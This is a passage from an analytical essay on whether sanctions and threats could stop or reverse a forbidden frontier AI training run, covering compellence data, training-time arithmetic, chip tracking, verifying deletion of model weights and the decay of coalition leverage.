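Outside the nuclear field, Sechser's data on threats of force show a higher success rate. Targets complied in full in 87 of his 210 episodes, or 41.4%. He distinguishes full compliance, partial compliance and refusal. He doesn't count a target as complying if the sender took what it wanted, so the American threat against Iraq in 1990 counts as a failure, even though the coalition later drove Iraqi troops out of Kuwait. Iran's release of the American embassy hostages in 1981 doesn't count as a success either, because the threat of force had faded by then.

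Sechser's data include bluffs, as well as demands so harsh that the sender may have hoped for a refusal that would justify war. He keeps them because observers can often recognize an insincere threat only in hindsight. Including them presumably lowers the success rate.

Stronger senders succeeded less often. Those that spent more on their armed forces than the target succeeded 36.2% of the time, against 59.6% for the rest. Nuclear-armed states that threatened states without nuclear weapons succeeded in only six of 33 episodes. For American threats alone, estimates of the success rate range from 18% to 31%, depending on the method. Weak states probably make threats only when they have a good chance of success, while strong ones can risk failure or demand more, so these figures don't show that power is a handicap.

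Senders that mobilized troops or held conspicuous maneuvers succeeded half the time, compared with one time in eight for those that only made the demand. That fits the idea that committing resources to a threat makes it more credible. But governments are also more likely to mobilize when they care a lot about the outcome, and their determination may be what persuades the target.

*Success of economic sanctions threats* (Walentek, Broere and colleagues, 2021) uses the Threat and Imposition of Sanctions (TIES) dataset, which covers 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005. By a strict definition, 27% of the cases succeeded, or 40% if negotiated settlements count as successes.

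| Type of threat | Cases | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| American sanctions against ongoing nuclear programmes (Miller's book) | 22 | 14% |
| Threats of force demanding a change (Sechser) | 210 | 41% |
| The same, where the sender spent more on its military | 163 | 36% |
| Economic sanctions, threatened or imposed, strict definition (Walentek and colleagues) | 1,412 | 27% |
| The same, including negotiated settlements | 1,412 | 40% |

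Walentek and colleagues also looked separately at 280 threats that the sender never carried out, which ended with either the target making concessions or the sender letting the matter drop. The compilers of TIES had used news reports from the time to rate the expected cost to the target as minor, major or severe, and each step up multiplied the odds of success by almost six. If a threat of minor harm had a 30% chance of success, a threat of major harm would have about a 72% chance. Cost appeared to matter about equally for threats and for sanctions in force.

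Diplomatic ties made more difference to whether threats or imposed sanctions worked better. Between allies, threats were more likely to succeed than imposed sanctions, but this advantage disappeared as the diplomatic distance between sender and target grew. Walentek and colleagues suggest that allies are better at judging each other's determination, so a target can tell when to give in early. This is consistent with Miller's argument that close partners rarely need to be sanctioned, but it doesn't show whether the allies that gave in were refraining from an act or reversing one.

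The TIES dataset records whether the sender carried out its threat and what the dispute was about, but its categories don't separate demands that a state refrain from doing something from demands that it reverse what it has already done. One category, ending the proliferation of weapons or materials, could cover both a state that has just ordered its first centrifuges and a state with a stockpile of bombs.

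Walentek and colleagues begin with an example of a successful threat. In 1991 the United States threatened to withhold a $10 billion housing loan unless Israel froze settlement construction in the occupied territories. Israel refused at first, then gave in. The United States was asking Israel to stop building, not to remove existing settlements, and a demand for removal might well have failed under the same pressure. A dataset that records only the subject and the outcome would not distinguish between the two demands.

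No large dataset of sanctions appears to classify every demand by whether the target must hold back from an action or reverse one it has already taken, and newer studies have not filled this gap. *The Right Tool* (Petrovics 2021) considers the inadvertent risks of efforts against nuclear programmes as well as their chance of success, which is useful because a failed threat may leave the sender worse off than if it had done nothing.

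### Why the success rates can't be compared

Comparing the 14% for ongoing programmes with the long list of states that never built a bomb can't show how much harder compellence is than deterrence. Most states on that list never wanted nuclear weapons, and nobody can say exactly which of the others were held back by sanctions, because successful deterrence leaves no event to count.

Even datasets that include threats have this problem. As Sechser notes, some of the most important deterrent threats work without being stated. TIES includes laws that threaten a particular country, but general laws like those Congress passed in the 1970s don't name a target. If a state quietly shelved its plans because of such a law, TIES would have no record of it.

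An example with invented numbers shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose 100 states want a forbidden capability, which is worth 1 to the first state, 2 to the second, and so on up to 100. Sanctions would cost each state a little over 60. Assume that preventing and reversing are equally hard, so a state gives way at either stage if sanctions would cost it more than the capability is worth. The threat should then work on 60 of the 100 states, whether or not they have built the capability.

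Now suppose that ten states, spread evenly across the range, build the capability before the threat becomes credible. The other 90 know they will be sanctioned if they build, so 54 hold back and 36 build. The sender sanctions all 46 states that have the capability. Six of the ten early builders give it up, because for them it isn't worth the sanctions. The other 40 builders refuse. The sender therefore succeeds at reversal in six of 46 cases, or 13%, almost the same as the rate for ongoing nuclear programmes.

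Selection alone could therefore produce the entire gap between a 60% success rate at prevention and a 13% success rate at reversal, even if finishing the act made no difference. But finishing the act may also matter. If reversal took twice as large a sanction as prevention, only three of the early builders would give way, and the success rate at reversal would drop to about 7%. In a set of 22 cases, a 13% rate means roughly three successes and a 7% rate means one or two, so we can't tell from Miller's data whether finishing the act made a difference.

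Selection could also bias the comparison in the other direction. A sender that thinks it cannot get a finished programme reversed may never make the demand. Those cases would be missing from the record of compellence, so its success rate would look higher than it should.

In the example, the early builders are the informative states because they didn't start in defiance of a credible threat. South Korea and Taiwan were in roughly that position. A good study would look for a sanctions policy that surprised governments when some had not yet started building, some were halfway and some had finished. It would then compare states at different stages that depended equally on the sender and wanted the capability for similar reasons. If those that had finished gave way less often, finishing would probably be the cause.

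The American laws of the 1970s come close to such a surprise, but they affected too few states. A study would need about 40 states in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 30%. Fewer than a dozen states started nuclear programmes in the two decades before 1980, and they differed in many other ways.

Trade disputes, which make up about half of the cases in TIES, could supply the numbers. A researcher could separate threats over a tariff that a government was still considering from threats over one already in force. The stakes are much lower than in a dispute over weapons, however, and governments may repeal tariffs more readily than they give up a source of military power. Laboratory experiments avoid the selection problem because the researcher decides who faces which threat, and compellence has proved harder than deterrence in them. But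 their subjects are individuals playing for small stakes, so the size of the difference for governments remains uncertain.

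## Finishing before sanctions can take effect

A state that expects sanctions for a forbidden act has good reason to finish the act before anyone can respond. Once it has finished, others must demand that it undo the act rather than stop, which took a threat more than three times as large in the earlier numerical example. Political scientists call a gain made this way a fait accompli, in which one side changes the situation on its own and the others must accept the change or bear the burden of reversing it. India and Pakistan each did this in 1998, when they tested nuclear weapons and faced new sanctions only afterwards.

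Maass (2021) explains in *Salami Tactics* that if only force can undo the change, the state that objects has to start the fight and bears responsibility for any war that follows. Maass quotes the political scientists Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who wrote that the former defender "is now the potential challenger".

### Seizing instead of bargaining

Most of the evidence on faits accomplis concerns land. In *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017), the political scientist Dan Altman compared territory that states seized with territory they obtained through threats. Jackson (2016), in *Grappling with the Fait Accompli*, reports that seizing it was more successful. Onishi (大西, 2023), in *既成事実化への対応策としての強要・強制外交*, a Japanese study of how states respond to such seizures, reports that Altman found most land taken since 1918 was taken by fait accompli. Recent cases have tended to involve small areas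 with no inhabitants or garrison.

Altman's new book, *Taking Territory*, draws on 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024, according to the description at Sanctum Books. According to the summary of its argument by Dartmouth's Dickey Center, *Dan Altman* (2026), states before 1945 often started a war and then occupied large territories, but today they more often seize a small region and then try to avoid a war.

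Ahmer Tarar's *A Strategic Logic of the Military Fait Accompli* (2016) uses game theory to explain why a state would seize land when it could bargain for it. In its model, two states dispute something that can be divided, and the dissatisfied state can either open negotiations or take a share. Hastey's *Faits Accomplis in the Shadow of Shifting Power* (2020) builds a related model in which seizing land causes losses, though smaller ones than war does.

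An invented example shows how the two ideas fit together. Suppose the defender holds 100 square kilometres, and the challenger would have a 30% chance of winning all of it in a war. War would do each side as much harm as losing 20 square kilometres. If the defender fights, it can expect to end up with the equivalent of 70 − 20 = 50, so it would rather lose anything less than half the land than fight. If seizing land does the challenger as much harm as losing 5 square kilometres, it can take just under 50 and come out about 45 ahead, compared with 30 − 20 = 10 from going to war.

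The defender would do better to hand over 45 in advance. The challenger would be no worse off, and the defender would keep an extra 5. But the defender could fortify the land during negotiations. If the fortifications raised the cost of seizing it from 5 to 40, the challenger could no longer gain more than 10 by any method, and the defender would have no reason to offer more than that. The defender might promise not to fortify, but once talks began it would have an incentive to break the promise. Tarar's explanation, as Jackson describes it, is mainly that the challenger seizes the land because it doesn't trust the defender to leave it unfortified.

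A government that wants to train a forbidden model is in a similar position. If it asks the other parties to raise the limit, it reveals what it wants, and they can restrict its chip supply while they consider the request.

### Ten attempts to reverse a seizure

In Sechser's data on threats of force, Onishi found ten cases since 1945 in which a state demanded that another reverse a fait accompli. Only one succeeded, the American demand that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba. Of all the threats since 1945 in the data, a third succeeded. The nine failures, which include Britain's demand that Argentina leave the Falkland Islands and the American demand that Iraq leave Kuwait, all led to fighting. In six, someone later restored the old situation by force.

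Ten cases are too few to support a firm conclusion. If the true success rate were one in three, ten attempts would still produce at most one success about 10% of the time. The challengers were also unusual in that they had gone ahead partly because they believed nobody would fight them, or that they could cope if somebody did.

Those beliefs were hard to change afterwards. When Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalized the Suez Canal in 1956, he thought a British attack was most likely at the start and would become less likely as world opinion moved in Egypt's favor. He kept this view even as British and French forces gathered, and he thought their ultimatum was a bluff. Argentina's leaders also dismissed repeated American warnings that Britain was preparing to fight.

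This is less hopeful than the evidence from South Korea and Taiwan, where governments that had underestimated the risk of sanctions did change course. But those governments still had years of work left, while Nasser already had the canal. Onishi's cases also concern military pressure. A government that doubts the threat from an approaching fleet may also doubt the threat of an embargo, but giving in to an embargo may be less humiliating than retreating from an army.

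### How far land resembles technology

Most of Altman's cases of land seizure involve small islands, rugged and thinly populated land, or covert infiltration, as an article in War on the Rocks points out. The defender can often decide that such places aren't worth a war. A powerful AI model might be worth much more, so other states could be readier to respond to its training than to a land seizure.

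A land seizure is also hard to hide for long, because the owner eventually notices the soldiers, whereas a government might finish a training run without outsiders knowing. But troops can occupy an islet in an afternoon, while a large training run takes weeks and its data centre takes months to build. Secrecy therefore matters more for training a model than for seizing an islet, because the state has to maintain it for longer.

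Weapons programmes are a closer comparison. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models a state that can invest in military power while a rival watches. If the rival can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the state from investing and there is peace. If the investment can escape detection, the state may be tempted to present its new power as a fait accompli. The threat in this model is war, which can stop a programme far more abruptly than sanctions can. Detection should still matter for sanctions, because a coalition can't sanction a training run it doesn't know about.

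Another War on the Rocks article argues that the fait accompli describes state behavior in cyberspace better than coercion does, though imperfectly. States mostly break into networks and take what they want without first issuing demands.

### The timing condition

Sanctions that work by hurting the target can stop an act under way only if

*time to detect + time to decide + time for sanctions to hurt < time to finish*

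All four periods have to be measured from the moment the state begins the act. A target may give in before it feels any harm because it believes the harm is coming. But a target that believed this from the beginning would probably not have started, so the condition matters most for targets that doubted the threat.

The duration of a training run is the number of operations it needs divided by the combined speed of the chips. The H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, can perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training, after allowing for time lost to moving data. A cluster of 10,000 H100s can perform about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, so it would finish a run of 10²⁵ operations (FLOP) in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

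| Chips | Run of 10²⁴ FLOP | Run of 10²⁵ FLOP | Run of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 128 | 7 months | 6 years | 62 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

These times assume that every chip stays equally productive as the cluster grows, which is optimistic for the largest clusters. Newer chips are faster, so they would shorten every entry.

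In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Their draft gives a government 36 hours to acknowledge a concern about its conduct, five days to clarify the matter and 24 hours to give inspectors access. If these periods are consecutive, they total seven and a half days. That is fast for diplomacy, but a cluster of 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP before the time for clarification expired.

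The larger run of 10²⁵ FLOP leaves slightly more time for sanctions to work. Suppose an intelligence agency notices it after ten days, the seven and a half days of questions and inspection follow, and the coalition takes another week to agree on sanctions. That adds up to 24.5 days, leaving four to five days for the sanctions to change the target's mind before the run ends.

Trade sanctions usually take much longer to work. Before the Second World War, the United States, Britain and the Netherlands restricted trade with Japan, which depended on imports of oil, rubber and metals. Hastey quotes the war minister, Hideki Tojo, warning in 1941 that if Japan did nothing, "we would become a third-class nation after two or three years". Even two years is about 25 times as long as the training run.

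Some sanctions hurt sooner. A government that loses access to its foreign bank accounts notices the same day. But a state that has spent months planning a secret training run can move its money first, and most governments can withstand a month of financial trouble. Slow pressure helped Truman against de Gaulle in 1945, but it is a disadvantage against a state that needs only a few more weeks to finish its run.

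The timing condition also helps explain why sanctions worked better against South Korea and Taiwan than they would against a training run. A nuclear weapons programme takes years and needs reactors or enrichment plants, so there was time to find the two programmes, argue about them and apply pressure before either country had a bomb.

### Making the race longer

A coalition can improve its chances by responding faster, starting its response earlier or slowing the run. It can shorten the decision by agreeing on sanctions in advance, but diplomats can hardly fit the remaining steps into 29 days. The larger gains therefore have to come from starting the response before the run begins and from slowing the computing.

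The coalition can respond sooner if it monitors data centre construction. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest planned gigawatt-scale one will take 12. Based on the shorter figure, he recommends that any state leaving an AI agreement give four months' notice, so that the signatories can stay ahead of an outsider that has bought enough chips and begun building.

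Adding four months of construction to the 29-day run gives the coalition about 150 days. If it spots the site after a month and then needs two weeks for questions and a decision, it has more than three months left. That is too short for an embargo that takes two years to hurt, but long enough to block a delivery of chips. Cutting off supplies to an unfinished data centre can work without changing the government's mind, because the building is useless without chips. Once the chips are in place, a cut-off can only affect the next run.

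Watching construction helps much less against a state that secretly uses its existing data centres for a forbidden run. Small sites are also easy to miss. The 10,000 H100s in the example alone draw about 7 megawatts and might fit in an ordinary industrial building. Finke notes that construction could become faster if the smallest restricted data centre becomes easier to build.

For these reasons, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips over relying on finding secret data centres. Developers can also spread a run over many sites that work together, none of which looks large enough to matter. Few companies make AI chips, so inspectors can follow them from the factory. Inspectors could begin by counting chips and installing cameras. Later, they could check each chip's location by measuring how quickly it responds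 to servers around the world, provided nobody can extract the secret key that identifies it.

The draft agreement takes this approach. It forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. As the table shows, a hidden cluster of that size would need about five years to reach the 10²⁴ limit. A government could try to link such clusters, but it would need 63 of them to finish in a month. At the draft's estimate of $500,000 for 16 chips, the chips would cost a little over $30 million, which most governments could afford. It would be harder to get 1,000 chips past the tracking system and make them work together over ordinary connections.

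Tracking has to be very accurate in a country with many chips. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP uses about seven million H100-hours. If a country has a million H100s and inspectors can account for 99% of their time, the other 1% equals 10,000 chips running continuously, which could finish the run in 29 days. Scher and Thiergart describe how a data centre could account for enough of its chip-hours to show that too few remain for a violation. They think this would be hard to do convincingly, and say that most of the verification methods they review need years of development.

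Slower computing would directly increase the time a violator needs to finish. One method Scher and Thiergart favor is to limit how much data can enter or leave a group of, say, 128 chips. The chips could still answer users' questions, which takes little data, but groups couldn't efficiently exchange the much larger volumes needed to train a model together. A group of 128 H100s working alone would need about six years for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the government tampered with the restriction, inspectors might notice before the run had gone far.

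A coalition can also forbid training runs well below the size it fears. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 10²⁶ FLOP and the limit is 10²⁴. A government using 10,000 H100s crosses the limit on the third day but needs another 286 days to reach the dangerous size. During those months the coalition can still demand a halt, and the government has to give up only an unfinished model. If the limit were 10²⁶, the government would already have a dangerous model when it broke the limit.

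Scher and colleagues chose a low limit partly because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model requires. They note that several existing models are already slightly above it. But a low limit also bans many harmless runs, so the coalition has more cases to police and may be reluctant to impose an embargo over any one of them. The margin also shrinks as methods improve. If better algorithms halved the computation needed for the dangerous model, training it would take 145 days instead of 289.

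A low limit must also be clear. Altman (2015) argues in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* that red lines with gray areas are especially open to faits accomplis. Even a numerical limit on FLOP can have gray areas, because a developer could split one run into two, or train an old model further, and dispute whether the total counts. A government could also exceed the limit by 10% and then by 30%, assuming that neither step would seem worth an embargo.

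Altman recommends tripwires in his slides for the consultancy NSI (2018), since announcing a clear policy is often not enough. The Western troops in Cold War Berlin were a tripwire. They couldn't have held the city, but the Soviet Union would have had to attack them to take it. Permanent inspectors at a data centre could play a somewhat similar role, because a government would have to deceive or expel them before starting a forbidden run, and an expulsion would alert everyone on the first day. Soldiers are a stronger tripwire because an attack on them creates pressure to fight, whereas governments have often tolerated the expulsion of inspectors.

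### When pressure makes a state hurry

Threats aimed at an early step can backfire if they convince a state that it must act now or never. Suppose a government expects a net gain of 10 from a forbidden run today, after allowing for possible sanctions. It expects to gain 25 if it waits a year for better chips, so it waits. If a coalition then announces that it will cut off chip sales in six months, waiting is worth nothing but a run today is still worth 10, so the government starts the run with the chips it has.

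Japan's decision to go to war in 1941 followed a similar logic. In Hastey's account, Tojo knew that fighting the United States while still at war in China could be devastating, but he expected Japan to decline steadily if it did nothing. Japan made several last attempts to reopen trade, but in November President Roosevelt refused a temporary arrangement that would have restored limited oil exports. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor the following month. The sanctions influenced Japan before they took full effect, but they pushed it toward war.

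Japan was already conquering its neighbors when the restrictions tightened, so the case is weak evidence of how threats affect a state that has only begun to prepare. But Hastey also cites Taylor Fravel's finding that China has used force in territorial disputes when it thought its position was weakening. Governments seem to take more risks when they expect to be worse off later.

In the example, if the government didn't yet have enough chips, the coalition could prevent the rush by cutting off sales immediately. If the government already had enough, the coalition would have to reduce its payoff from today's run by more than 10, or make restraint worth more than 10. Scher and colleagues suggest offering states that join their agreement security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. If that access were worth 15 to the government, it would again prefer to wait.

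Fear of a fait accompli can also make the other side hurry. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a rival that knows it might fail to detect a secret programme may attack without conclusive evidence that one exists. Hastey finds that the mere option of a fait accompli makes a declining state more willing to start a preventive war. A coalition that might not detect a 29-day run could likewise impose sanctions on suspicion, which would weaken its own deterrent threat.

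## What a finished training run leaves behind and what can be undone

If a coalition can't respond before a training run ends, the most it can achieve afterwards depends on what the run leaves behind. The developer has the weights, its chips, staff who know how to repeat the run, and whatever the model has already written or designed. It may also have customers who use the model every day.

| What remains | Can the state give it up? | Can others check? | How fast could the state get it back? |
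|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, by erasing every copy | Only on machines that inspectors know about | Minutes with a hidden copy, otherwise a new run |
| Chips and data centres | Yes, by handing them over or destroying them | Largely, because inspectors can count them | Months if it can buy chips, many years if it must make them |
| Methods and staff knowledge | No | Inspectors can see where people work, but not what they remember | It never loses them |
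| Code, research and smaller models made with the big one | In part | Rarely | Often it never loses them |
| Users' access | Yes, by closing the service | Easily for a public service, hardly at all for secret use | Minutes, if the weights survive |

A nuclear warhead is much easier to surrender than a model. Inspectors can count warheads, and a state that hands over ten has ten fewer. Warheads also contain plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only large and expensive plants can make. Inspectors can compare the material a state hands over with what its plants could have produced, although some doubt always remains.

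Model weights contain nothing scarce, so they are easy to copy. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. It would fit on a consumer hard drive, and a 100-gigabit network link could copy it in under three minutes. A state that hands over some copies could therefore easily have kept another.

### Checking that the weights are gone

Engineers have made some progress on proving that a particular machine is empty. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a method for which the inspector must know how much data the machine can hold. The inspector fills the machine with random data that can't be compressed, then requests randomly chosen pieces of it. If the weights are still hidden on the machine, it won't have room for all the random data, so it will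 fail some of the requests.

If someone hides the 2-terabyte model on a machine that can store 100 terabytes, 2% of the random data will be missing. Each request has a 2% chance of landing on missing data, so 300 requests would have a 99.8% chance of exposing the cheating. The machine might try to fetch the missing pieces from another computer, but that takes at least ten times as long as reading its own working memory, which responds in about 100 nanoseconds. The inspector can time the responses to detect this or unplug the network to prevent it.

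Cankaya lists several unsolved problems. Nobody appears to have shown that timing over a data centre's network can distinguish one server's memory from another's, and flash drives may have spare capacity that a wipe doesn't reach. Wiping is also slow, though it takes far less time than a dispute over sanctions. After initial experiments with Nvidia's H200 chips, samdorey estimated in *Memory Wipes* that wiping a newer GB200 system would take about 24 hours, or 43 minutes without its disks.

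The larger difficulty is that the method only works on machines the inspector can reach. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists an "asymmetric burden of proof" for negative claims among the challenges of checking AI agreements. Inspectors could disprove a state's claim to have deleted its model by finding a single copy, but they could not prove the claim true however many empty machines they checked.

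Suppose a coalition thinks there is a 50% chance that a government has hidden a copy. The government then wipes every machine it has declared and passes every test. A cheating government would have done the same, so the estimate should stay at 50%. If the coalition's spies had a one in five chance of finding a hidden copy and found nothing, the estimate should fall only to 44%. A whistleblower could change it much more, which is one reason the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues promises whistleblowers asylum.

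Deletion is easier to verify if inspectors have controlled the copies from the start. Scher and Thiergart suggest securing a data centre so that weights can't leave it, then monitoring it closely. Cankaya proposes attaching devices to its cables that record a short digital fingerprint of all traffic in and out. Inspectors could later demand an explanation for any large transfer, and guards could check what people carried out of the building. Under those conditions, wiping the machines inside would be convincing evidence of deletion.

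These precautions work best against a developer that exceeds a limit inside a monitored site. A government training a model in secret wouldn't install the devices, and a government that broke the agreement openly could expel the inspectors and copy the weights the same day.

### Open release

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it is no longer realistic to demand their deletion. The Chinese company Moonshot, for example, published the weights of its Kimi K2 model in July 2025, which broke no agreement. Moonshot could erase its own copies and take down the download page, but every copy already downloaded would still work. Even under threat, neither Moonshot nor the Chinese government could recall those copies, because neither controls the people who have them.

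Scher and colleagues accept that governments can't stop people from using models that developers have already released, but they would limit further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP. They estimate that a hidden cluster of 16 H100s would need about 73 days to reach that limit, assuming faster and less precise arithmetic than the training times given earlier did. Inspectors would therefore have some chance of preventing major changes. Small adjustments, such as training a model to stop refusing certain requests, take far less computation and would be almost impossible to police.

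A state could also deliberately publish its weights so that it could no longer back down, whatever others demanded. This would be a commitment of the kind Schelling described. But publishing the weights would also give the model to the state's rivals, so a state that wanted a military or commercial advantage would have a strong reason not to.

### What people know and what the model has already made

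Even if a government deletes its training code and keeps no hidden copies, its engineers will still have what they learned. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to building the most advanced models. That is few enough for inspectors to interview many of them and keep track of where they work. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, set a precedent by keeping former Soviet weapons scientists employed on peaceful projects. Such schemes can make it harder to assemble a team for a second run.

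This affects what a deletion is worth to each side. In the earlier numerical example, a target that gave up its capability lost something worth 100. If its engineers could secretly retrain the model for 20, the target would lose only 20 and some months by deleting it. It would be more willing to comply, but the coalition would gain only the delay. To gain more, the coalition would also have to deter the second run, and the target would then be giving up the full 100 again.

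The model's output may be even harder to undo. Engineers may have put code it wrote into thousands of other programs, and scientists may have published what it discovered. The developer may also have used its answers to train smaller models, which can pick up part of its ability. Each smaller model is a separate set of files, and an inspector without the training records might not be able to tell where it came from.

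The model's output matters most if the model is good at AI research. Suppose it finds a training method that halves the computation needed for the next model. The developer would still have the method after deleting the model. A coalition that takes a year to get every copy of the weights deleted may therefore achieve much less than one that takes a month.

Access to the model is the easiest product of a training run to withdraw. The developer can close its service in minutes, and outsiders can check by trying to use it. But the developer can reopen the service just as quickly if it still has the weights, and outsiders can't tell from a public shutdown whether the army is still using the model.

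### How surrendered chips lose their value

Chips are the part of a training run most like a warhead, because they are physical objects that few factories can make and that inspectors can watch being destroyed. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues treats even broken chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction, and it forbids salvaging parts without permission.

Counting the chips a state hands over is easier than proving it has no others. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Known small companies own some of the rest, but hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Satellites can reliably find sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

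The chips a state keeps also become more useful over time, because better methods reduce the computation needed to train a model of a given ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They used results from 38 tests to put 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training computation *F* as

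*C = k × ln F + b*

where *k* shows how much extra computation helps and *b* reflects the quality of the methods. To estimate *k*, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods, and got 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a fixed capability therefore falls by a factor of *e* to the power of 0.297/0.168, or about six, each year.

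At that rate, a result that took 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 1.7 × 10²⁴ after one year and 2.8 × 10²³ after two. Suppose a state trains a forbidden model on 10,000 H100s, then deletes it and surrenders 9,000 of the chips. The remaining 1,000 would need 289 days to repeat the run with the original methods, or eight days with methods improved by two years of progress at the sixfold rate.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Computation needed after one year | Computation needed after two years | Time for 1,000 H100s to repeat the run after two years |
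|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 289 days |
| 1.5 times | 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 128 days |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 32 days |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 8 days |

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. The three families of Meta models gave different values of *k*, and the resulting estimates range from no improvement to a fiftyfold gain each year. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold. The gains may also be smaller for smaller runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that a decade of progress might have made runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP only about 20 times more efficient, compared with an earlier overall estimate of 22,000 times. But a run of 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP is 28 million times larger than those runs, so this effect may not slow the decay much in the first two years.

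The decay also weakens the limit on training. After two years at the sixfold rate, the repeat run would need less than the 10²⁴ FLOP at which the draft agreement bans training outright. Inspectors would still have to approve the run, but they might not recognize what it could produce. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) expect new methods to make any fixed limit obsolete and recommend that experts revise the limit regularly.

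A ban on research into more efficient training, which Scher and colleagues propose, would slow the decay. If training became only 1.5 times as efficient each year, then after two years the 1,000 remaining chips would need about four months instead of eight days. A state that had already broken the agreement might ignore the ban, but it could no longer copy improvements that researchers elsewhere would otherwise have published. The ban would have to be very effective, because progress sometimes comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2.

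### From controlling training to controlling use

If a dangerous model survives, preventing the next training run is not enough. Scher and colleagues point out that once a model can cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments have to control how people use it as well as what they train. They say the same of a model that can do much of the work of AI research, because it could find methods that make up for a shortage of chips. Their draft focuses on training, and they warn that controls on use would have to be more invasive.

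Use is harder to control because harmful and harmless uses can look the same from outside. Inspectors can block training by limiting the connections between chips, but planning a cyberattack with a model may take the same chips and about as much power as helping a student with homework. To tell them apart, someone has to examine the model's prompts and answers, which may include trade secrets or military plans. Cankaya considers the secret use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose the hardest violation to catch.

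Researchers are working on ways to check how AI is used without handing everything to a foreign inspector. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that the inspector keep only fingerprints of a data centre's traffic, then pick some at random and have the owner reproduce the original work in a secure facility. If enough samples match, the data centre can't have had much time left for hidden work. This works only if a model gives exactly the same answer when rerun, and small differences in how chips round numbers could prevent that. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that ordinary software can reproduce answers exactly, even on different generations of Nvidia chips, if the inspector knows certain details of the original setup.

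These checks cover only the computers a state has declared. An earlier version of the first paper, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), does not cover undeclared ones, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges the same limit for monitoring devices built into chips. A government that has kept a forbidden model against the coalition's wishes is also unlikely to let foreign inspectors sample its computers' work.

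### Why outsiders keep some leverage

Even a government that refuses all inspection needs chips and electricity to run its model, and it needs more of both if it wants the model to do more work. Language models write in tokens, or short pieces of text, and each token takes roughly two operations per weight. At best, 10,000 H100s could therefore run about 40,000 copies of the trillion-weight model at once, each writing 50 tokens a second, and 16 H100s could run about 64. Those 16 chips would have just enough memory to hold the model if the developer compressed the weights to one byte each, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring under the draft agreement could still run it.

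This leverage is more useful against some dangers than others. A government needs tens of thousands of copies of the model to run much of its economy or speed up its whole research effort, and the coalition can restrict that number by limiting the government's chips. But fewer than 64 copies may be enough to help design a biological weapon.

Chips also wear out or become outdated, typically within a few years according to Scher and colleagues, and replacements are hard to make. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only three companies produce the fast memory that AI chips need, and that only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. Without access to these suppliers, a state might need a decade or more to build its own chip industry. China already has part of such an industry, so outsiders have less leverage there than over a country that imports all its chips.

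Better methods also weaken this leverage. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that they cut the cost of running openly available models of a fixed ability by a factor of about 3.2 each year, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 6.8, not counting cheaper chips. With a yearly gain of 3.2 times, a state that lost a fifth of its original chips every year could still do about six times as much work after two years as at the start. However, much of the gain probably comes from newer, smaller models that match older ones. A state that could run only its original weights would gain less, so the coalition's leverage over use would last longer if it could also prevent further training.

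## States that gave up finished weapons, and states that did not

A state that can give up a finished capability may still refuse to. Ten states have built their own nuclear weapons, and only South Africa has dismantled them. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that the other nine all continued to improve their arsenals in 2025. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up nuclear weapons they had inherited from the Soviet Union. Iraq and Syria surrendered or destroyed chemical weapons, though Syria did not give up all of its stockpile.

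### South Africa's six bombs

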